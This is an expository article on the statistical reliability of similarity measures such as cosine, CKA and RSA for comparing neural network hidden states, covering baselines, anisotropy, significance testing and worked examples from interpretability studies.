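# Statistical reliability of the similarity measures used to compare hidden states in neural networks

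## Hidden states, similarity scores and significance tests

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In a language model, each layer produces one hidden state for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and researchers often average these over the tokens of a sentence to get one list for the whole sentence. A hidden state has perhaps 128 numbers in a toy model and several thousand in a large one. A single number seldom means much alone, so interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, mostly compute similarity scores between two hidden states or two large collections of them.

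A high similarity score, such as a cosine of 0.97, supports a claim only if unrelated hidden states score lower and a fresh sample of sentences or a second training run would give about the same number. Significance tests and confidence intervals are the usual tools for checking a score's reliability, but not every study of hidden states uses them.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 53 measures, writes the hidden states of a layer as a matrix with N rows and D columns. Each row represents one item, such as a sentence or an image, and each column corresponds to one neuron.

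### What researchers compare

The simplest comparison is between two vectors inside one model, usually scored by cosine similarity. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) used it to find the layers at which a multilingual model represents a question in Spanish or Hindi much as it represents the English version. They ran matched pairs of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark through each model, averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each prompt, and took the cosine between the two averages at every layer. In Bloom-7.1B, the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 through the middle layers, then fell in the last layers, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. In the middle layers of Qwen-3-32B, it was about 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi.

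Tamo and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the languages share a space of meanings. Their main text reports means and standard deviations over prompts, but no significance test and no cosine similarity for prompts that are not translations of each other, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.97 comes from shared meaning.

Researchers also compare a model's hidden states for the same input before and after a change, often using cosine similarity. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer GPT-2 on English and then on German or Finnish. For each of 20 test sentences per language, they computed the cosine between the averaged hidden state in the English-only model and the averaged hidden state after training on the second language. For English sentences, the mean cosine was between 0.76 and 0.87 in the two transformer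 layers but below zero in the embedding layer, where tokens enter the network.

Oddly, German and Finnish sentences moved closer to their English-only states as training went on. For Finnish, the mean cosine similarity in the second transformer layer rose from 0.70 to 0.81 between the first and second pass through the data. Benymon and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may have concentrated in shared directions, which would raise the cosine regardless of what the sentences meant. They did not check this with a control using unrelated or scrambled sentences.

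*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) keeps the model fixed and compares its hidden states for the same user query under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. It mainly uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to score similarity, with cosine similarity as a supplement.

CKA is also the usual choice when researchers compare whole layers or whole models across many inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to a core group of 14 language models and computed CKA for all 91 pairs. The models' hidden states were more similar on problems that at most four models solved (mean CKA 0.897) than on problems that ten or more solved (0.830).

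The two measures are sometimes used together. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables of data, reports both CKA and mean cosine for each pair of layers. In that study, CKA describes the overall arrangement of the samples, and cosine describes whether each sample's vector keeps its direction.

### Cosine, Pearson and Spearman

For two vectors x and y with n entries each, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

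$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. The score does not fall evenly as the angle grows. Klabunde and colleagues point out that vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart.

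Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Replace the smallest entry of each vector by 1, the next by 2 and so on, then correlate. If no entries tie and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks at position i, this simplifies to

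$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman therefore registers only order, and any stretching of the scale that keeps the order leaves it alone.

The vectors x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (3, 2, 1) have a dot product of 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and each has length √14, so their cosine is 10/14, or 0.71. The Pearson correlation is computed after subtracting each vector's mean, which is 2 in both cases. That leaves (-1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, -1), which are exact opposites, so the correlation is -1. Spearman's correlation is also -1 because the ranks are reversed. Adding 10 to every entry raises the cosine to 0.99 but leaves both correlations at -1. The entries of x still increase while those of y decrease, but the cosine mostly reflects the large offset that the vectors now share.

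"Centring" can mean two different operations. Pearson correlation subtracts from each vector its own mean, a single number averaged over neurons. CKA and several other measures first subtract the mean over all items, which is a vector with one average per neuron. Suppose the sample holds x = (1, 2, 3), y = (3, 2, 1) and a third item, (2, 8, 2). The mean over the three items is (2, 4, 2). Subtracting it turns x into (-1, -2, 1) and y into (1, -2, -1), and the cosine between them is then 0.33. The Pearson correlation of x and y is still -1, because it uses only those two vectors. Centring over items therefore makes the similarity of two hidden states depend on which other items are in the sample.

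Adding the same vector to every item leaves Pearson correlation unchanged only if the vector has the same number in every position. The survey's table of similarity functions lists Pearson correlation as unaffected without this condition. Adding (0, 6, 0) to both x and y changes their Pearson correlation from -1 to 0.85. A few neurons with a large average value can therefore dominate Pearson correlation as well as cosine, and only centring over items removes that average.

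### Measures for whole layers

Cosine needs the seventeenth entry of one vector to correspond to the seventeenth entry of the other. Within one model it does. Between separately trained networks, as Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, explain, the inputs match but the neurons do not. Shuffle the neurons of a network and a direct comparison with the original shows a large difference, although nothing of substance has changed. The two networks may also have different numbers of neurons. Klabunde and colleagues describe several families of measures that get round this, and five of them matter most for work on hidden states:

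- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates how similar every pair of items is within each network, then correlates the two tables.
- Kernel alignment, in the form of CKA, compares centred tables of dot products between items and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
- Canonical correlation analysis looks for weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, and averages the correlations it finds.
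- Procrustes measures rotate or reflect one set of hidden states until it lies as close as possible to the other, and report the distance that remains.
- Neighbour overlap finds the k items nearest to each item in both networks and averages the share of neighbours in common.

Each family of measures ignores certain differences between representations. Linear CKA gives a perfect score to two layers that differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. Canonical correlation analysis also ignores any other invertible linear transformation. This is a defect when a layer has more neurons than the researcher has items, because all full-rank representations then count as equivalent, even if they are unrelated. Klabunde and colleagues warn that different measures can give materially different results for the same pair of models. They cite a benchmark of more than 20 measures in which none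 did well on every test.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and intervals

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the relation of interest is absent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The null hypothesis has to match the claim. Usama and Chang tested the gap between CKA scores of 0.897 and 0.830 with 10,000 random shuffles and got p < 0.001, which is good evidence against hard and easy problems producing equal CKA. The test does not show that training made the models similar. In the same paper's baseline comparison, pairs of untrained, randomly initialised models had a mean CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained pairs.

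A p-value above the threshold does not settle whether a relation exists. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) says of its own tests on network units that failure to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence for it, since the test may lack power, meaning that it had too little chance of detecting a real relation.

A confidence interval gives a range of values rather than a yes-or-no result. If the procedure for a 95% interval were repeated many times with fresh samples, 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. Benymon and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrap. They drew 20 sentences with replacement from their original 20, recomputed the mean, repeated this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. In the first transformer layer, English sentences stayed closer to their original states after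 Finnish than after German by 0.031, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.048. In the second layer, the difference was -0.012, with an interval from -0.024 to 0.0025. Because this interval includes zero, even the sign of the difference is uncertain. The standard deviations in *LINGUAMAP* instead measure how much individual prompts differ from one another, and they do not shrink as the number of prompts grows.

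An effect size measures how large a difference or relation is, and has to be interpreted separately from the p-value. For example, some training runs in the bilingual study used elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for English. In the transformer layers, the penalty caused a tiny shift in mean cosine, less than 0.001, but the shift was consistent enough across the test sentences that the interval excluded zero in 13 of 16 comparisons.

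Standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by the spread of the data, can exaggerate a difference. The cosine for German and Finnish sentences differed by about 0.10 in the second layer, which gave a standardised effect size of 4.4, very large by ordinary standards. Benymon and colleagues attribute much of that figure to how little the cosine varied from sentence to sentence, and advise against reading it as a large effect on behaviour.

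Many people misunderstand these terms. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to the misinterpretations, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found the same errors even among people with advanced statistical training. One of the most common was believing that a significant result must be a large one.

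### What is random in a deterministic model

Significance tests assume that something varies by chance. A trained network is a fixed function, so the same input gives the same hidden state, or nearly the same one, every time. The chance variation comes from the researcher's selections, which could have been different. The sampling unit is whatever was drawn independently from the population that the claim is about, and the number of these units is the study's real number of observations.

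The sampling unit is usually the item. If a study uses twenty sentences, they are treated as a sample of all the sentences it could have used, and the confidence interval describes how much the mean would vary with another twenty. The conclusion then applies only to the network and layer tested. Benymon and colleagues acknowledge that, because they had one training run per condition, an interval that excludes zero gives no assurance that a second run would produce a similar result.

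The unit of analysis for claims about a training method is the training run. Training involves random choices, such as starting values and the order of the data, which a number called the seed controls. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much the seed matters when fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded which internal features were active together in each model, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and measured distance by how many links two models did not share, rather than by cosine. Fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Two fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half as far. Someone with a single fine-tuned model would have attributed the whole distance from the base model to the training method.

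Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of fine-tuned runs limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose fine-tuning changes the model no more than rerunning the recipe does, so that the base model behaves like one more run. With k fine-tuned runs, there are k + 1 models, any of which could have been the odd one out, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k + 1). Four runs give 0.2 at best, however large the effect, and reaching 0.05 this way would take 19 runs. The proof covers any symmetric similarity score, including cosine and CKA.

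Counting pairs instead of runs does not remove the limit, because the pairs share runs. Four runs make six pairs, but the six pairs give no extra guarantee. The same caution applies to the 91 pairs in the study by Usama and Chang, which come from 14 models that each appear in 13 pairs.

Even a fixed function can give slightly different results on different hardware. Chen and colleagues could rebuild their graphs bit for bit on the same type of graphics processor, but on a different type the rebuilt graph changed about as much as it does with a different seed. They withdrew an earlier finding that had relied on mixing results from the two types.

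Prompts add another layer of sampling. *The System Prompt Illusion* computes CKA over the tokens of each query and then averages over 100 queries. The queries are the sampling units here, because the tokens of a query are sampled together and each hidden state depends on the tokens before it. A claim about system prompts in general would also need a sample of system prompts, because 100 queries under one wording provide little evidence about other wordings.

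The choice of layer can decide the result, although researchers don't choose layers at random. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Mean CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, for the same models and problems. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) avoids picking a layer by averaging CKA over every pair of layers in two models. It checks that a second aggregation method and four variants of CKA show the same trends.

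Testing many layers and reporting those that pass is riskier, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Benymon and colleagues computed 72 contrasts without correcting for multiple comparisons. If no real differences existed, three or four of the 95% intervals would still be expected to exclude zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a starker example using a randomly initialised BERT, an untrained language model. The study passes 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlates its averaged hidden states with whether each review is positive or negative, testing one layer and one direction of variation at a time. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case because the correlations are no longer significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. In harder cases, an effect is large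 relative to chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a randomised network.

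## What cosine similarity shows between unrelated hidden states

The simplest baseline for the cosine similarity expected between unrelated hidden states is the cosine of two random directions. Some studies use this baseline to test significance, but it fits real hidden states badly because networks use their dimensions unevenly and the hidden states of a layer tend to share a common direction.

### Two random directions

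If two vectors with d entries are independent and every direction is equally likely, their cosine similarity has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The expected value is 0 because the products of their entries are as likely to be negative as positive. Scaling both vectors to length 1 leaves the cosine unchanged and makes each vector's squared entries add up to 1, so each squared entry averages 1/d. The cosine is then the sum of d uncorrelated products, each with an average square of 1/d × 1/d, so its variance is d × 1/d², or 1/d.

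A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and the cosine between two random vectors of that length has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156. A cosine of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from 0, and about one random pair in 700 would have a cosine at least that far from 0.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies this calculation to text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole passages. It sets the significance threshold at three standard deviations because 99.7% of random pairs fall within that range.

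The formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) sampled 10,000 pairs of 300-dimensional embeddings after transforming them so that every direction had the same variance. The inverse of the variance of their cosines was 309.7, close to the predicted 300. Hidden states taken straight from a network do not meet this equal-variance assumption.

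### Effective dimension

Suppose the hidden states still average to zero but vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ_i be the variance along the i-th principal direction, one of the perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, worked out this case for data such as gene-expression measurements. The dot product of two independent vectors has variance Σλ_i², and each squared length averages Σλ_i. Treating the lengths as constant gives

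$$\mathrm{Var}(\cos)\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}=\frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here d_eff is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d_eff equals n. Variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 8²/20, or 3.2, although the vectors can vary in five directions.

An effective dimension of 50 gives a standard deviation of 0.14, however many neurons the layer has. A cosine of 0.05 is then about a third of a standard deviation from 0, and about 70% of unrelated pairs would have cosines further from 0. An effective dimension of 50 is realistic. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports participation ratios for 19 text encoders, and BERT-base effectively used about 50 of its 768 dimensions. GPT-2 used about 2. The approximation breaks down at values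 that low because it assumes that no single direction dominates.

Accounting for uneven spread also matters for larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the vector that each layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds to the running hidden state. Vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about -0.2. The researchers interpret this as each layer partly undoing the one before, and they count any cosine below -0.1 as a correction. For random directions, -0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from 0. But the vectors are very unevenly spread, with 500 to 800 principal directions carrying 80% of their variance, so the researchers also computed the cosine between adjacent layers on different tokens. These cosines had a mean of -0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about what 940 evenly used dimensions would give. Against this baseline, -0.1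 is 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. Most corrections had cosines between -0.15 and -0.25, so they still stand out clearly.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) defines the true effective dimension over the whole population of inputs, but researchers typically compute it from a sample, and a small sample makes it look too low. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) gives the example of 256 items drawn from a 64-dimensional distribution with equal variances, whose measured participation ratio is only about 51. For evenly spread data, the inverse of the measured value is roughly 1/d + 1/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items. By that rule, 256 items would give about 241 for a layer that used all 4,096 dimensions equally. This error makes a test based on effective dimension too cautious.

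### A shared mean direction

Both calculations assume that the hidden states average to zero. Usually they don't. Write two unrelated hidden states as x = μ + ε and y = μ + η, where μ is the mean of the layer and ε and η are independent noise with mean zero and total variance S. In the dot product x·y, every term that contains noise averages to zero, which leaves ‖μ‖². The squared length of each vector averages ‖μ‖² + S. The expected cosine is therefore about

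$$E[\cos(x,y)]\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+S}$$

Smith and colleagues give the same formula. If the squared length of the mean equals the total variance of the noise, unrelated hidden states have an expected cosine of 0.5. With 4,096 equally noisy neurons, the standard deviation of their cosines would be about 0.01. Under the random-direction test, a typical unrelated pair would be 32 standard deviations from 0.

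Real layers have means of roughly this size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average hidden state for each type of token in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the distance of these averages from their common centre was around 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. The formula then gives expected cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92. The deeper layers of Gemma-2 have ratios of 0.6 to 0.7, which give expected cosines of 0.67 to 0.74. Single hidden states vary more than averages do, so their baseline would be somewhat lower.

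The baseline also depends on which of the model's vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, through Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. The mean cosine was 0.9999 for the final states and 0.453 for the averaged token outputs. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves that averaging also gives longer texts higher scores, because it shrinks the noise and leaves the mean intact.

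### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the input. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured it in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, averaged about 0.

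These baselines can reverse the meaning of a score. Suppose the hidden states of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. Context would seem to matter little if the average for random words were 0, but if it were 0.99, the word's occurrences would resemble each other less than random words do. Ethayarajh therefore estimated a baseline for every layer from 1,000 random words and subtracted it from that layer's scores.

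Ethayarajh described hidden states as lying in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this narrowness to a few neurons. Each neuron adds one term to the cosine, the product of its values in the two vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For u = (50, 1, -1, 1) and v = (50, -1, 1, 1), the cosine is 0.998, and the first neuron accounts for essentially all of it. Without that neuron, the cosine is -0.33.

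Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each neuron's contribution to the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, using four models with 768 neurons per layer. In the most anisotropic layers, one to three neurons, which they named rogue dimensions, produced most of the average cosine. They then removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosine of every pair and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

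| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest neuron | Variation explained without the top neuron | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

A neuron with a large, steady value raises every cosine by about the same amount and hardly changes which pairs score highest. The neuron that contributes most to cosine similarity in GPT-2 mostly behaves this way. A neuron whose value varies widely also changes the ranking, and in layer 11 of BERT a single neuron determines nearly the whole ranking.

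Rogue dimensions often respond to full stops or to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens that each come first in their input have a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Yet setting these dimensions to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. With five dimensions removed, the average cosine of random pairs was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space.

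### When rank-based measures beat cosine

Parupudi tested how much this uneven geometry harms cosine similarity in practice. The study covers 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, 19 similarity measures that need no tuning, and seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. For each combination, Parupudi computed the Spearman correlation between the measure's scores and the labels, which shows how well the measure ranks pairs regardless of its baseline.

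Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if one neuron holds more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative measure improved on cosine by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders and 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. Spearman correlation between the entries of the two vectors improved on cosine by 0.053 on the crowded encoders, so little of the 0.055 comes from choosing the best of several measures. Canberra distance, which scales each neuron's difference by the size of its values, gained 0.051, and the plain sum of absolute differences gained 0.028. Cosine averaged 0.324 on the crowded encoders and 0.602 on the others, so a better measure closes only a small part of that gap.

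Pearson correlation, which leaves rogue dimensions in place, ranked pairs almost exactly as cosine similarity did, with a difference of at most 0.0002 on any encoder.

The reported p-value for the gain on crowded encoders, 3 × 10⁻¹², exaggerates the evidence because its calculation assumes that 63 combinations of encoder and dataset are independent, when they come from only nine encoders. The correlation across encoders between the gain and the share of variance in the largest neuron is more convincing. It was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, the most extreme case.

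The average cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69, because a high average makes a single cosine hard to interpret but does not necessarily distort the ranking of pairs. In E5-large, for example, random pairs average 0.70, but the largest neuron holds only 0.2% of the variance, and no alternative improved usefully on cosine.

Parupudi argues that the encoder's geometry matters and its training objective does not. As evidence, E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective, yet it is crowded and gains from alternatives to cosine similarity, while multilingual BERT is a plain language model that counts as well spread and does not gain. The evidence from multilingual BERT is weaker than it appears, because its participation ratio is nearly the same as BERT-base's and the two are classified differently only because they fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold.

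To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten principal directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by 10%. All nine crowded encoders changed in the same direction, which gives p = 0.002, the smallest value possible with nine encoders. Parupudi does not claim that this proves causation, because removing the top directions also removes any information they carry.

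### What each remedy discards

**Subtracting the mean over items** removes μ from the formula for the expected cosine. Unrelated pairs then average slightly below 0, at about -1/(n - 1), because n vectors that sum to zero must on average point slightly away from each other. With 20 sentences, the average is about -0.05, which is as large in magnitude as some effects of interest.

Centring removes whatever the hidden states have in common. If all the inputs are Spanish exam questions, it removes much of the information that they are in Spanish or come from an exam. Subtracting each version's own mean when comparing a model before and after training also hides any shift that affected every input equally.

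The vectors' average has to be subtracted before they are scaled to length 1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) illustrates this with unembedding vectors, which turn the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Their mean cosine with their own average was 0.518. Scaling them to length 1 nearly destroyed the pattern in their dot products with a fixed direction, unless the average was subtracted first.

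Centring subtracts each neuron's mean but leaves its variance unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Centring helped substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three highly variable neurons still determined the ranking.

Standardising the dimensions means subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the items. All neurons then have the same variance, so a rogue dimension counts no more than any other. This remedy worked best in the comparison with human ratings, improving the match everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better, although they had seemed to represent word meaning poorly when judged by raw cosines.

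Standardising gives every neuron the same variance, so a neuron that barely responds to anything counts as much, noise included, as one that carries a strong signal. It doesn't remove correlations between neurons, so the effective dimension can still be far below d.

The "all-but-the-top" procedure subtracts the mean from every vector, finds the principal directions with the most variance and deletes each vector's component along them. Mu and Viswanath, who proposed it in 2018, suggested removing about d/100 directions from d-dimensional vectors, which is 7 for BERT-base and 41 for a layer with 4,096 neurons.

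Removing directions from hidden states discards any information in them. On Parupudi's well-spread encoders, removing ten directions lowered cosine similarity's correlation with the labels by 0.014 on average. The result also depends on how many directions the researcher chooses to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel got a better match for RoBERTa by removing one direction than by removing seven, and they found no significant improvement for the last layer of GPT-2, however many they removed. Parupudi's GPT-2 embeddings did improve, but those were averages over sentences, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel tested single words.

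Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the entries in two hidden states and ignores their sizes. A rogue dimension takes the highest or lowest rank, so it can contribute at most about 3/d to the correlation in a model with d neurons per layer, or 0.4% when d is 768. The score for a pair also does not depend on the rest of the sample. Ranking improved the match with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardising or removing directions.

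The Spearman correlation between unrelated hidden states is also positive when some neurons have higher average activations than others, because the neurons then rank in much the same order in both states. It therefore needs a measured baseline as much as cosine similarity does.

### How to build a baseline from random pairs

The most direct solution is to measure what unrelated items score in the same model and layer.

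1. Extract the baseline vectors exactly as for the main comparison, with the same prompt format, token positions and averaging over tokens. If the main comparison uses centring or another remedy, apply it here too.
2. Pair items that lack the relation under test and match in other respects, including length.
3. Compute the cosine for many such pairs, separately for each layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 random pairs per layer.
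4. Keep the whole distribution. The mean gives the baseline, and the spread indicates how unusual the observed score is.

Tamo and colleagues found cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between exam questions and their translations. A suitable baseline would pair the Spanish version of one question with the English version of a different one. This keeps the two languages, the exam format and any wording that the prompts share, so a higher score for true translations would be evidence that the content of the question affects the similarity. If the mismatched pairs averaged 0.95, most of the 0.97 would be unrelated to that content. Random sentences from the web would make a poorer baseline because they also differ from exam questions in style.

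*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* adds a useful check, which is to divide the length of the mean hidden state by the mean length of the hidden states. The square of this ratio should be close to the average cosine of random pairs, by the formula for a shared mean, so a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a baseline cosine of about 0.64. A large gap between the squared ratio and the average cosine suggests that a few very long vectors dominate the mean.

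A study can report the baseline beside the raw score, subtract it as Ethayarajh did, or rescale. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, estimated the baseline b for each layer from random pairs of questions with different answers and converted each cosine s to

$$\tilde{s}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Subtracting the baseline (the average cosine between random pairs) and dividing by 1 minus the baseline gives a score that averages 0 for random pairs and equals 1 for identical directions. A raw cosine of 0.97 becomes 0.70 if the baseline is 0.90, but 0.25 if it is 0.96. When the baseline is close to 1, the division magnifies tiny differences. With Mamba's baseline of 0.9999, a change of 0.00005 in the raw cosine would move the rescaled score by 0.5. For this reason, Park and colleagues plotted raw differences when they compared layers.

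Pairs that share a sentence are not independent, just as pairs that share a model are not. The baseline's precision therefore depends mainly on the number of sentences, and a formal test, such as a permutation test, has to shuffle whole sentences.

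## Correlating two similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two representations only by how similar the same items are to one another in each, so their neurons do not need to correspond. The representations can come from different networks, or one can come from a brain or from behaviour. The result is a correlation over pairs of items, often hundreds of thousands. Because many pairs share an item, the usual formula for a correlation's precision can greatly overstate how certain the result is.

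### RSA step by step

RSA comes from neuroscience, where Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out a standard version of it. Applied to hidden states, it has four steps:

1. Choose n items and record each item's hidden state in both representations.
2. Within each representation, compute the similarity of every pair of items, usually as a cosine or a Pearson correlation. This gives one n × n similarity matrix per representation.
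3. Keep only the entries above the diagonal and write them out as a list, in the same order for both matrices. The diagonal compares each item with itself and the lower half repeats the upper half, so n items leave n(n - 1)/2 numbers.
4. Compute the Pearson or Spearman correlation of the two lists.

Neuroscientists usually tabulate dissimilarities, such as 1 minus the cosine. Doing this in both matrices leaves the correlation unchanged.

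With four words there are six pairs. Suppose two networks give these similarities:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| cat, car | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cat, bus | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog, car | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| dog, bus | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| car, bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The Pearson correlation of the two columns is 0.94, mainly because both networks place the animals together and the vehicles together. The Spearman correlation is only 0.69, because ranking gives more weight to the small disagreements among the four dissimilar pairs.

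Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because they see no general reason to expect a linear relation between the similarities in a brain and those in a model. Spearman correlation can mislead when one matrix contains many exact ties, for example because a researcher has coded all animals as equally similar. In a simulation with 92 items, two such simplified models had higher Spearman correlations with the data than the model that had generated the data. Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation based on how often two values come in the same order in both matrices, was higher for the true model. Cosines between hidden states rarely tie, so this problem mostly affects comparisons with hand-made categories.

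### Word associations and hidden states in eight models

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used RSA to measure how much of a language model's internal arrangement of words shows up in its behaviour. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million responses from two tasks.

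In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials per cue, every other noun appeared as a candidate exactly once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. For each task, they counted how often each cue led to each response, reduced the weight of responses that were frequent across all cues, and took the cosine between the rows of weighted counts for each pair of cues.

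They also extracted a hidden state for each noun at every layer, using four kinds of context. For the first, they averaged the hidden states over 50 natural sentences containing the noun. The other three were single prompts, one asking about the word's meaning and two giving the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the mean over the vocabulary before computing cosines. The 5,000 nouns form about 12.5 million pairs, of which they sampled 500,000 for the Pearson correlations.

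For comparison, they correlated the hidden-state similarities with similarities from FastText (a set of fixed word vectors), from BERT and from the other seven models combined. The table gives averages over all models and layers.

| Compared with hidden states | Natural sentences | Single prompts | Mean of all four contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other seven models | 0.573 | 0.792 to 0.802 | 0.74 |
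| Forced choice | 0.346 | 0.432 to 0.463 | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.153 | 0.207 to 0.215 | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.140 | 0.178 to 0.199 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.081 | 0.115 to 0.117 | 0.11 |

Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that forced choice reveals much more about how the hidden states are arranged than free association does. They attribute the difference to sparse data. Free association allows any response, so two cues often share few responses and the cosine between them is noisy.

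The gap between forced choice and free association is much smaller among close neighbours. On average, 19.7% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also among its five nearest by forced choice, compared with 18.1% for free association and 0.1% expected by chance. Free association therefore identifies a word's nearest neighbours almost as well as forced choice, but does worse on the many weakly related pairs that dominate the correlation.

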